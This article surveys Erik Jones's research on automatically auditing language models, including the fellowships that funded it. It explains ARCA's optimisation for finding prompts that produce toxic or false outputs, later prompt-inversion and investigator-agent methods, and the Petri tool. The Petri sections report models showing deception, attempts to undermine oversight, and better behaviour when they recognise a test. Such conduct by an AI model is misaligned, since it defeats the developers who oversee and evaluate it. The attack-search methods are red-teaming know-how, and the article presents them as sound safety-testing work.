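# Erik Jones's research on auditing language models, and the fellowship that funded it

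## Which fellowship paid for the research, and what auditing means

Erik Jones is a computer scientist who develops automatic ways to find failures in language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. His main subject is auditing, which means searching a model for unwanted behaviour before its developer releases it or many people use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Erik Jones*, he earned a BS in mathematics and an MS in computer science at Stanford, then became a PhD student of Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists as his affiliation. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) listed him as an Anthropic researcher in April 2025.

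Jones held the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, which comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, funded it. People sometimes mistake Jones for a 2021 fellow of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, a programme of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but the published lists for 2021 and 2022 do not include him.

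### The class lists

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Every grant discussed here predates the change, so the older name fits them better.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* records an award of about $1,000,000 over five years, made in April 2021 to PhD students chosen from 397 applicants. It gives the number of researchers as four but includes five biographies. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists five researchers and about $1,300,000 for the same class. That is about $250,000 each for four researchers and $260,000 each for five, so Open Philanthropy's total most likely leaves out one of the five. Either way, there is no unnamed sixth fellow who could be Jones.

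The following year's list, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, has eleven names and a total of about $1,840,000. Asterisks mark five people who had also won Buterin fellowships, and Open Philanthropy and FLI split their cost equally. (Open Philanthropy refers to the five as postdoctoral fellows, which must be a mistake, since their biographies describe PhD students.) Jones is not on the list. If he were one of the five, joint funding would be an obvious way to reconcile the two attributions.

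FLI's own announcement came on 1 August 2022. Will Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, introduced eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, whom a panel of 25 academics had picked from almost 100 applications. Erik Jones was one of the eight, with a project on the "robustness of forthcoming machine learning systems". (Will Jones, who wrote the newsletter, is someone else.) The institute still has Erik Jones in the class of 2022 on its current fellowship page, the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Side by side, the lists look like this:

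| Year and list | PhD fellows |
|---|---|
| 2021, Open Philanthropy | Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| 2022, Open Philanthropy only | Maksym Andriushchenko, Adam Gleave, Qian Huang, Daniel Kunin, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco |
| 2022, both | Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Johannes Treutlein |
| 2022, FLI only | Stephen Casper, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan |

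*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), which searches for inputs that lead a model to a chosen failure, also credits a Buterin fellowship with supporting Jones. It credits an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship too, but for supporting his co-author Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University. (She is on neither list above, so her fellowship presumably came from an earlier class.) The paper also had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research. Jones credited the Buterin fellowship again in later work from Berkeley.

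Not every paper mentions the fellowship. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022), which used ideas from psychology to look for whole kinds of error, credits only an NSF grant. It first came out in February 2022, months before FLI announced its fellows. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023), on stopping models from making things up, thanks colleagues but names no funder. The 2025 forecasting paper names no funder either, and Jones had an employer by then. A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that the fellowship didn't support the work, since a fellowship pays a student's stipend whether or not a given paper mentions it.

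The cause of the mistake is unknown, but Jones may have been confused with Erik Jenner, who was about to start a PhD at Berkeley in 2022 and won both awards that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* mentions the Open Philanthropy award in a note above his biography. The two men have similar names and were at the same university and in the same FLI class. They had different advisers (Jenner's was Stuart Russell) and went to different companies. Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Confusion between the two would explain the wrong funder better than the wrong year, because Jenner was in the 2022 class. Someone may instead have misread the 2023 acknowledgements, where Raghunathan's award comes straight after Jones's.

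### Open Philanthropy's real links to the work

Open Philanthropy's fellowship is connected to this research through Jones's coauthors, most clearly Raghunathan. Meena Jagadeesan, a 2021 fellow, had Steinhardt as one of her three advisers. The *Erik Jones* page on dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists a 2024 paper on feedback loops by Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt. One of the four was an Open Philanthropy fellow, and two were Buterin fellows. The 2025 forecasting paper lists Jesse Mu of Anthropic as an author. This is probably the 2021 fellow of the same name, who was a Stanford student working on language and interpretability, though the match is based only on name and field.

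Open Philanthropy also funded Steinhardt's group in other ways. It recommended $1,111,000 over three years to Berkeley so that Steinhardt could "fund students" to work on robustness and related problems. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates that grant to December 2019. Another $1,443,540, also over three years, followed in March 2022 for a company to build and run a computing cluster for the lab, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy gave a further $100,000 for the lab's running costs. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes Steinhardt as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

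Two other grants have little to do with Jones. A grant of $53,983 in August 2021 paid for a course on forecasting (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)*). A grant of $2,587,634 for computing came in May 2025, when Jones was already at Anthropic (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*).

So some of Open Philanthropy's money may have helped Jones's research. The 2019 grant funded students in his lab and field during years when he was there, and he may well have run experiments on the cluster. But a grant to a lab does not identify the students it supports, and the acknowledgements described above mention neither the student funding nor the cluster.

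### What the fellowships paid for and asked in return

Both awards ran for five years. FLI's 2022 terms covered tuition and fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Open Philanthropy published only the class totals, which it called estimates because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain.

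The fellowships differed more in the research they were meant to support. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable, and planned gatherings once or twice a year for the 2021 class. FLI limited its award to work on AI existential safety. It was open to students starting a PhD in 2022 who planned to work on the subject, and to existing students who would otherwise have no funding for such work. Jones was at Berkeley before the FLI fellowship began, so he presumably qualified as an existing student.

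FLI's current page defines existential safety research as work on catastrophes that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, or technical work that could make them very unlikely. Preventing smaller harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars, counts only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing the larger risk. Jones's early audits looked for things like insults and factual errors in models that were small even then. Their relevance to existential safety depends on whether the methods carry over to stronger systems. The 2023 paper makes that case, using examples of future models that delete a user's files or empty bank accounts.

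Under the current terms, a new fellow must agree to donate half their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to a charity acceptable to both sides if they take a job within two years at a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic among those companies. The pledge was part of the terms by the round that closed in November 2025. It would matter a great deal to someone with Jones's career, but the July 2022 newsletter sets out the terms for his class and includes no such pledge, so there is no reason to think it bound him. FLI has paused the programme and took no applications in the autumn of 2026.

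### Tokens, prompts and what a test can miss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The text that a user or tester supplies is the prompt, and the model's response is the output. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Some rule then picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. Jones and colleagues write the prompt as x₁, …, xₘ and the output as o₁, …, oₙ, so that the model supplies, at each step i,

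p(v | x₁, …, xₘ, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

for every possible token v.

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.4 and "floor" 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "mat" every time. Sampling, the usual alternative, draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "floor" about three times in ten. Greedy decoding is convenient for research because each prompt has exactly one output, so anyone with the same model can check a reported failure. But a response with a probability of 0.3 may never appear in a greedy test, even though users would see it often if the model sampled its tokens.

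Developers commonly test models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. That works well for measuring how often a model gets ordinary things right and badly for finding rare failures, mostly because of scale. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for models in use. If a failure occurs independently on a fraction q of queries, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

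1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model fails on one query in 100,000, a benchmark of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while a billion queries in real use would produce around 10,000 cases. An error rate that low would be excellent for most purposes, but not if the error is deleting someone's files or explaining how to make a poison.

A larger benchmark helps only up to a point, because its questions may not resemble what users eventually ask. People who write test questions also tend to think of failures they can already imagine, while some of the inputs that cause a model to fail look like nonsense. A benchmark score also counts errors without ranking them by severity. Jones and Steinhardt make this complaint about code-writing models, since a program that wipes a home directory is far worse than one that fails to run.

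An auditor works backwards from an unwanted behaviour, looking for inputs that produce it. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, has the same aim, and people often do it by hand. Jones's work is largely about automating this search.

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and filter out bad outputs as they appear. Jones and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this. Filters also block harmless text, and these mistakes can fall disproportionately on particular groups of people. Filtering also takes time, which may be unacceptable when the model is steering a robot or a car. An audit happens beforehand and can find problems that the filter's scoring rule would only partly cover. It cannot prove that a model is safe, though, because a search that finds nothing may have missed existing problems.

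GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. No one can try them all, so an automatic audit needs a way to tell which changes to a prompt bring it closer to producing the failure.

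## Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen failure

In their 2023 paper, Jones and colleagues treated auditing as an optimisation problem, using an algorithm called ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) to search for the prompt and output with the highest score. The models they tested are tiny by current standards and newer methods have overtaken ARCA, but later auditing tools have run into many of the same difficulties.

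### Turning a failure into a score

The auditor first writes an auditing objective, φ(x, o), which scores a prompt x and an output o together and is high when they show the behaviour sought. To find French prompts that a model continues in English, φ adds a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is. To find a prompt that produces a particular name, φ is 1 if the output is that name and 0 otherwise. The task is then to

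maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o,

where f(x) is the model's greedy completion of x. Without the constraint this would be trivial, since anyone can write down a French phrase followed by an English one. The hard part is finding a pair that the model would actually produce.

Very few pairs qualify. Tokens are also discrete, so a program can't move gradually from one prompt to another. With greedy decoding, a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the output unchanged, so the output doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. In mathematical terms, the constraint is not differentiable.

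Jones and colleagues replaced the constraint with a reward for probable outputs. ARCA maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where λ sets the weight of the second term and log p(o | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the output tokens, each given everything before it. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand now improves the score, even if greedy decoding would still choose something else.

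If the whole output has a probability above 0.5, it must be the greedy completion. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token must also be above 0.5, and no other token can be more likely in that position. In practice, outputs with much lower probabilities were often greedy completions too. The program checks that an output is the greedy completion before it reports a success, so the change can make it miss failures but can't make it report an output that the model would not give.

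ARCA searches for the prompt and the output together. It can, for example, make the output closer to English and then adjust the prompt to make that output more likely. Changing only the prompt would give it very indirect control over the output.

### Changing one token at a time

ARCA starts with random tokens and goes through the positions in turn, looking for the replacement that most improves the score while the other tokens stay fixed. Trying every token in the vocabulary would take about 50,000 runs of GPT-2 for a single replacement, so ARCA uses a quick estimate to shortlist candidates.

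Earlier methods used a gradient to make this estimate. A language model represents each token v as a list of numbers called its embedding, eᵥ. The gradient measures how the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying one gradient by every embedding in the vocabulary gives an estimated score for every token at once.

This works badly for output tokens. Suppose the output is "to the head" and the program is replacing "head". A good replacement has to be likely after the prompt and "to the", but the gradient of the log-probability only captures how a token affects the tokens after it. No tokens follow "head", so that gradient is zero. The estimate may favour a word that looks English but that the model would never write there.

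Jones and colleagues solved this by splitting the score for putting v at position i of the output. One part is exact:

λ log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x)

and the rest is an estimate of

φ(x, o with v at position i) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v).

By the chain rule of probability, the two parts add up to the full score. The exact part measures how likely v is given the text before it. Computing it takes little compute because one run of the model covers the whole vocabulary. The method needs the gradient only for φ and for v's effect on the rest of the output.

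ARCA also takes its gradients in a different place. Earlier methods used the token currently in the position, which gives a poor estimate for tokens with very different embeddings. ARCA uses k random tokens and averages the results:

(1/k) Σⱼ eᵥ · ∇ⱼ

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient at the j-th random token. Jones and colleagues conjectured that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the vocabulary as a whole. In their experiments, one replacement went like this:

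1. Run the model once to get the exact part for every token. (Prompt tokens skip this step, because the whole output comes after them.)
2. Average the gradients at 32 random tokens to estimate the rest of the score.
3. Add the two parts together, rank the vocabulary and keep the best 32 tokens.
4. Compute the full score for those 32 and keep the winner.

The program stops when the output is the greedy completion and φ is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise it stops after 50 rounds. Successful searches for three-token outputs took an average of 11.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

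### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues audited a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion. They compared ARCA with two existing methods. AutoPrompt, from 2020, also uses gradients to make a shortlist, but it takes a single gradient at the current token and computes no part of the shortlist scores exactly. GBDA, from 2021, gradually adjusts a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each position, then picks the most probable token in each.

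In some tests, the output was fixed and the program searched for a prompt that would produce it. The targets included 992 toxic phrases of one to three tokens, taken from comments on online articles, and the names of the 100 US senators in October 2022. The prompt and output could not share tokens, which ruled out simple copying.

All three methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token phrases. Some of those phrases may be impossible to produce with greedy decoding, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates for only the phrases that at least one run of any method had produced. The table's first row uses that measure.

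| Target output | Model | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic phrases that some method reached | GPT-2 | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators, any prompt | GPT-2 | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| Senators, lowercase prompts | GPT-2 | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| Senators, any prompt | GPT-J | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| Senators, lowercase prompts | GPT-J | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

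When the output is fixed, the exact part of the score plays no role, so ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt here came from averaging the gradients. The exact part mattered much more when the output was free to change. When Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts with toxic outputs, without choosing the outputs in advance, ARCA found them reliably and AutoPrompt never did. AutoPrompt also found no French or German prompts with English outputs, a task where ARCA succeeded less often than it had with toxicity.

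Searching for prompts that GPT-2 completes with senators' names turned up several factual mistakes. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who had since left that office, and "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas. People might type prompts like these, but ARCA chose them because they led to a particular name, so they don't show how often GPT-2 would be wrong when asked who represents Oklahoma.

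### When the score misses the point

An optimiser finds whatever scores highest, even if that isn't what the auditor wanted. This happened when Jones and colleagues tried to measure toxicity with a neural classifier, a model trained to judge whole passages. The search returned text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic.

They switched to a word-level score, running the classifier on each token separately and adding up the logarithms of the results. A prompt counted as harmless if every token had a toxicity probability below 0.01, and an output counted as toxic if at least one token was above 0.5. The search could no longer exploit strange combinations of words, and the program could score the whole vocabulary in advance. But a word-level score doesn't account for meaning, so it misses insults made of ordinary words.

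The language experiments also used a word-level score, and its weaknesses show in the results. GPT-2 continued one supposedly French prompt, "lieu chef tenant axe", with "to the head", but all four words in the prompt are also English. A supposedly German prompt, "bis albeit", led to "the most common", though "albeit" is English, not German. In many of these cases GPT-2 may have been continuing odd English instead of switching languages.

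Most of the prompts were gibberish unless Jones and colleagues fixed the opening words or added the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens to φ to make the search favour ordinary text. Even without these measures, the prompts found on GPT-J were more natural than those on GPT-2, so the researchers had some hope that the method would improve with better models.

ARCA needs gradients, and therefore the model's weights, so an outsider can't run it on a model available only through a company's website or programming interface. An outsider can instead find prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that had produced toxic phrases from GPT-2 and gave them to GPT-3. Four produced the identical phrase, 50 produced the same first token and 21 produced something toxic. The 21 toxic results are hard to interpret because the experiment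 didn't compare these prompts with others. It also didn't require the prompts to be harmless, and a random sample of similar ones is full of insults and swear words, so GPT-3 may simply have continued in the same tone.

### What a failed search means

ARCA cannot certify that a failure is absent, so the strength of a failed search as evidence depends on how often ARCA finds failures that do exist. The success rates in the table's first row don't measure this, because they exclude any phrase that a prompt could have produced but all three methods missed.

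In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) designed a test for this problem. They took passages from Wikipedia and tried up to a million short sequences in front of each one, looking for sequences that made GPT-2 produce an unusual next token. "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" the model is likely to close the bracket. Every test case therefore had a known solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%.

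This was harder than ARCA's original task because fixed text separated the tokens ARCA could change from the output. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this, and they thanked Jones, among others, for comments. But real prompts often contain text that the auditor can't change. Judging by these figures, a developer who ran ARCA in such a setting and found nothing would have learned very little.

Other researchers later used related searches to attack chatbots' safeguards. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) credit Jones's team as the first, to their knowledge, to propose auditing a language model by working back from output to input. Skapars's team took on the stricter task of recovering the exact prompt behind an output. They tested this with 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens on a model with 33 million parameters.

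Given the model's full set of scores for one output token, ARCA recovered 10.1% of the prompts, a similar method called GCG recovered 11.8%, and the researchers' own method, SODA, recovered 79.5%. Like GBDA, SODA gradually adjusts a blend of tokens instead of swapping one for another, so GBDA's poor results in 2023 don't show that the approach fails in general. Given only the output text, every method recovered less than 4%. An auditor looking for a failure that hasn't happened yet is closer to this second situation, since there are no recorded scores to match. But the auditor's task is easier in one way, because any prompt that causes the failure will do.

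Skapars and colleagues suggest that a failed search can be informative if the method's success rate is known. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. They argue that if it finds nothing, one can be 90% confident that no four-token prompt produced the output, but the correct figure also depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. A failed search lowers a 50% chance to about 9%, and a 90% chance to about 47%.

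Finding a failure can also mislead, because optimisers can turn up cases too rare ever to arise in practice, as Jones and colleagues objected in their 2025 forecasting paper. If people typed random five-token prompts into GPT-2 a billion times a day, any particular prompt would come up about once in 900 billion years. Real users don't type at random, so "Florida governor" is a much more useful discovery than a string of French fragments. The objection is weaker if someone is deliberately trying to cause the failure, since that person needs only one prompt.

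In the same paper, Jones and colleagues pointed out that optimisers miss failures when they search the wrong kind of input or get stuck on a solution that no small change can improve. They proposed forecasting rare failures from a sample of ordinary queries as an alternative, though they saw a use for both approaches.

### Auditing by AI agents

More recent tools use language models to write the prompts, so the prompts are much easier to read. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Steinhardt, trained one model to investigate another.

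The researchers first collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each desired response, and further training favoured those that gave the response a higher log-probability, log p(o | x), which ARCA also uses. The investigator tended to converge on a single strategy, such as asking the target to repeat a phrase, so later rounds penalised prompts that earlier versions would have written. Most of the computation happens during training, whereas ARCA starts from scratch for each search.

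The auditor can also describe the behaviour in words and have another model judge whether a response fits. Li and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, support 3,600 false answers to questions about common misconceptions. Taking the best of 25 prompts for each answer, they succeeded 85% of the time. They succeeded 81% of the time with 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. An investigator with only the first stage of training reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages added fairly little.

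Some of the successes are convincing. Asked about the sights and sounds that matadors use to provoke a bull, the model suggested that the cape's colour makes the animal charge, which is a myth. Others are more doubtful. One prompt was a melodramatic first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and the model played along. That counted as a hallucination, though most readers would call it fiction. Llama 3.1 8B also judged its own responses. As with ARCA's toxicity classifier, a high score didn't always mean the search had found the intended failure.

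Anthropic released an open auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. The user supplies a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An "auditor" model then acts out the situation with the target over many turns, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Petri can therefore look for failures that develop over a conversation, whereas ARCA searches only for a single prompt and output. It also works without the target's weights, so Anthropic could test its competitors' models. For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with harmful requests. Anthropic argued that there were by then too many possible behaviours for people to test by hand.

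The January 2026 version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), had 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models tried each of them, producing 362 transcripts for every model tested. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. The scores are best used for comparisons, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seed instructions invite a given behaviour, which Anthropic called "largely arbitrary".

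Capable models often realise that Petri is testing them and may behave better as a result, a problem ARCA didn't have with GPT-2. Anthropic made the scenarios more detailed and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%. The measurement covered only cases where a model mentioned the test in its reasoning, so silent recognition may not have fallen by as much. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave were now too subtle for them to notice.

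Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see the results as neutral. That makes sense, because Anthropic had been comparing its own models with its rivals'. Petri can also be used to check fixes for alignment failures. When Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix 10 such failures, the best fixes also improved results on Petri, which Claude had not seen while developing them.

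*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving Petri's auditing agents different background material, such as transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, could change the scores. The experiments covered coding agents and three behaviours, including sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Two developers could thus run the same tool on the same model and get different impressions of its safety.

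As with ARCA, the best check is a test with a known answer. *AuditBench* (2026) tests agents this way, by giving an investigator target models with hidden behaviours to uncover. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines each target 16 times with each set of tools, since a single run could succeed or fail by luck. Some tools only let the investigator converse with the target, while others read or alter the target's internal activity and so, like ARCA, require access to the model itself.

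## Finding kinds of failure instead of single examples

A single bad output, such as GPT-2 naming John Cornyn as an Oklahoma senator, gives a developer one error to fix but doesn't show whether the model gets other states wrong or what to test next. A systematic failure is a pattern of error that someone can describe in words and that covers many inputs. It is more useful to find because a developer can write new examples, measure how often it occurs and train the model against it. The difficulty is knowing which patterns to look for. Jones has worked on four studies of this problem, the first a year before ARCA, and each uses a different source of hypotheses.

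### Borrowing hypotheses from psychology

Jones and Steinhardt started with cognitive biases, the systematic ways human judgement departs from rationality. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had exposed many of these with carefully worded questions, without knowing how the brain produced the answers. Researchers can study a language model the same way, with no access to its weights.

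For each bias, Jones and Steinhardt changed prompts in a way that left the task essentially the same but might trigger a similar mistake. They then checked whether accuracy fell. Because any odd prompt might lower accuracy, they also looked for a telltale sign of the bias in the output. They mainly tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and took most of the prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests.

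One experiment drew on the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Most people would rather save 200 of 600 patients for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, but they prefer the gamble when the options are described by how many patients will die. To see if irrelevant information would also affect Codex, Jones and Steinhardt preceded each problem with an unrelated function ending in a useless line, such as one that prints "Hello world!". Codex had solved 32.9% of the original problems. With the added function, its accuracy fell by 22.3 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the line, and it copied the useless line into 81% of its answers, compared with 4.5% before. CodeGen, a model from Salesforce, had similar results.

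This is a failure from the user's point of view, but it may be a good prediction. If the first function in a file is an unfinished stub, the next one may well be a stub too. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledged that the most likely text can differ from the text a person wants.

The results on anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen, are less clear. The prompt included a similar but incorrect solution, sometimes followed by the first lines of the correct one. With one correct line, the incorrect solution cut Codex's accuracy from 47.2% to 29.9%. A distinctive loop from that solution appeared in 60.6% of answers, but 39.4% of answers were exact copies, which looks more like repeating the solution than adjusting it. With two correct lines, exact copies fell to 17.1% while the loop still appeared in 47.9%, so Codex was more often blending the two solutions.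 With no correct lines, the incorrect solution didn't lower accuracy.

Codex also tended to answer an easier question than the one in the prompt, an error psychologists call attribute substitution in people. Jones and Steinhardt took arithmetic requests that Codex always got right and added a misleading function name, such as "product_plus_2" for a function that should add its inputs. Accuracy fell below 5%, and Codex followed the name instead of the description in 52% to 80% of cases, depending on where the name appeared.

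### Deleting the wrong files

Jones and Steinhardt guessed that the same bias might lead to a more dangerous mistake, in which Codex checked only some of the conditions in a request that had several. They asked it to delete every file in a folder that imported all the Python packages on a list, for example statsmodels, plotly, seaborn and scipy.

Suppose the folder contains three files. One imports all four packages, one imports only statsmodels, and one imports only scipy. A correct program deletes just the first file. Codex wrote a program that deleted any file containing "import statsmodels", so it would delete the first two. In other cases, Codex wrote a program that deleted any file importing at least one of the listed packages, which here would delete all three. In logical terms, Codex replaced A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D with A or with A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D.

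Codex was correct on 90% of prompts that named one or two packages. With three or more, it wrongly deleted files on at least 80% of prompts, and as the list grew it relied more on the first package alone. The researchers tested only ten prompts for each length of list and scored the programs by hand. The wording also changed from "both" for two packages to "all of" for three or more, just where Codex began to fail, so the length of the list may not fully explain the failures. When Jones and Steinhardt described the function in a comment instead of giving an order, Codex still made many dangerous errors, but more of its programs were broken in harmless ways.

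### Do newer models have the same biases?

Codex is long obsolete, and its scores are weak evidence about current coding models. Later researchers have tested many more models for cognitive biases, mostly with written scenarios. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models, using decisions a manager might face. Each bias appeared in at least some models.

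*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that models that reason at length before answering were no less biased than similar non-reasoning models. It compared models from four families on 30 scenarios, allowing up to 8,192 tokens of thinking. If anything, the reasoning models were slightly more biased, though the difference could easily be chance. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Unlike extra thinking, telling the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring in all five relevant scenarios, but five is too few to be sure.

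Valencia-Clavijo (2025) also found anchoring in most of the tests in *Anchors in the Machine*, with large differences between models. *FramingQA* (2026) tested a related weakness by putting either the right answer or a wrong one into the wording of questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. Some of the nine models had good average accuracy but almost no consistency across wordings. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems.

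These findings suggest that human psychology is a useful but incomplete source of hypotheses, since five of Kraishan's six biases did not appear in their human form. Jones and Steinhardt had expected it to be incomplete, and wrote that models could also fail in ways that no familiar system does. The findings don't settle whether a current coding agent would misread a request to delete files.

### Sentences that an image generator can't tell apart

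In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) took their hypotheses from the model itself. They built a program called MultiMon to find failures in CLIP, a model that turns sentences and images into embeddings. Many image generators of the time used CLIP to turn the user's prompt into an embedding, then drew the picture from that embedding. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" have almost the same embedding, the generator will probably draw the same picture for both, and that picture will be wrong for at least one of them. Tong and colleagues called this erroneous agreement.

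MultiMon works in three steps:

1. Compare every pair of sentences in a large collection and keep the 150 pairs that CLIP treats as most alike, provided a second text model gives them a similarity below 0.7.
2. Show the pairs to a language model and ask what general kinds of mistake they reveal.
3. Give each description to a language model and ask for new pairs that fit it.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It takes little computation, so the program can search a large collection without generating any images. The second model excludes pairs that really do mean the same thing.

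GPT-4 named 14 patterns from two collections of sentences, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named eight. GPT-4's patterns included ignoring negation, confusing "few" with "many" and losing track of who is doing what to whom. Researchers already knew about some of these weaknesses, so GPT-4 might have been repeating its training data. Tong and colleagues checked by asking for patterns without showing any pairs. The language models produced only two of the 14, and new examples based on those descriptions fooled CLIP just 29.3% of the time.

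To see whether CLIP's mistakes led to wrong pictures, the researchers used Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate images for 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that began with random pairs of captions. Two of the authors labelled the images without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one image was wrong in 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's. The error rate for single images would be lower, at about 55% for MultiMon and 11% for the baseline if errors on the two images were independent.

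The descriptions could also be adapted to a particular use. When Tong and colleagues asked for examples relevant to self-driving cars, they got prompts that led a video generator to show a car failing to stop at a red light. A list of individual failures would have been hard to adapt this way, particularly if none of them involved traffic.

Many products relied on CLIP, so one flaw affected all of them. To fix it, developers would have had to repair CLIP and also retrain the systems built on it. Tong and colleagues also tested 27 inputs, which they had already chosen as illustrations for their paper, on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, which use different models to process prompts. About 70% of them failed there too. All of these image systems are now several generations old. The method can find a mistake only when two sentences are confused with each other, so it would miss a generator that draws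 a different wrong picture for each sentence.

### Words with side effects

Comparing embeddings is harder with a chatbot, because no single embedding determines its answer. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) applied a similar idea to the words people use in instructions. Someone who asks for an "enthusiastic" article expects it to be lively, not dishonest. The paper's method, TED (Thesaurus Error Detector), looks for words that affect a model's writing in ways people don't expect.

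TED first represents the effect of each word as a vector. Take a plain prompt x, such as "write an article about cats", and let o_w be the article the model writes when the prompt also includes the word w. The vector is

g(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x),

where the gradient is with respect to the embedding of one token in the plain prompt. It gives the direction in which to nudge that embedding to make the enthusiastic article more likely, without using the word "enthusiastic". TED averages this over 100 prompts. If two words have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, they should change the model's writing in similar ways.

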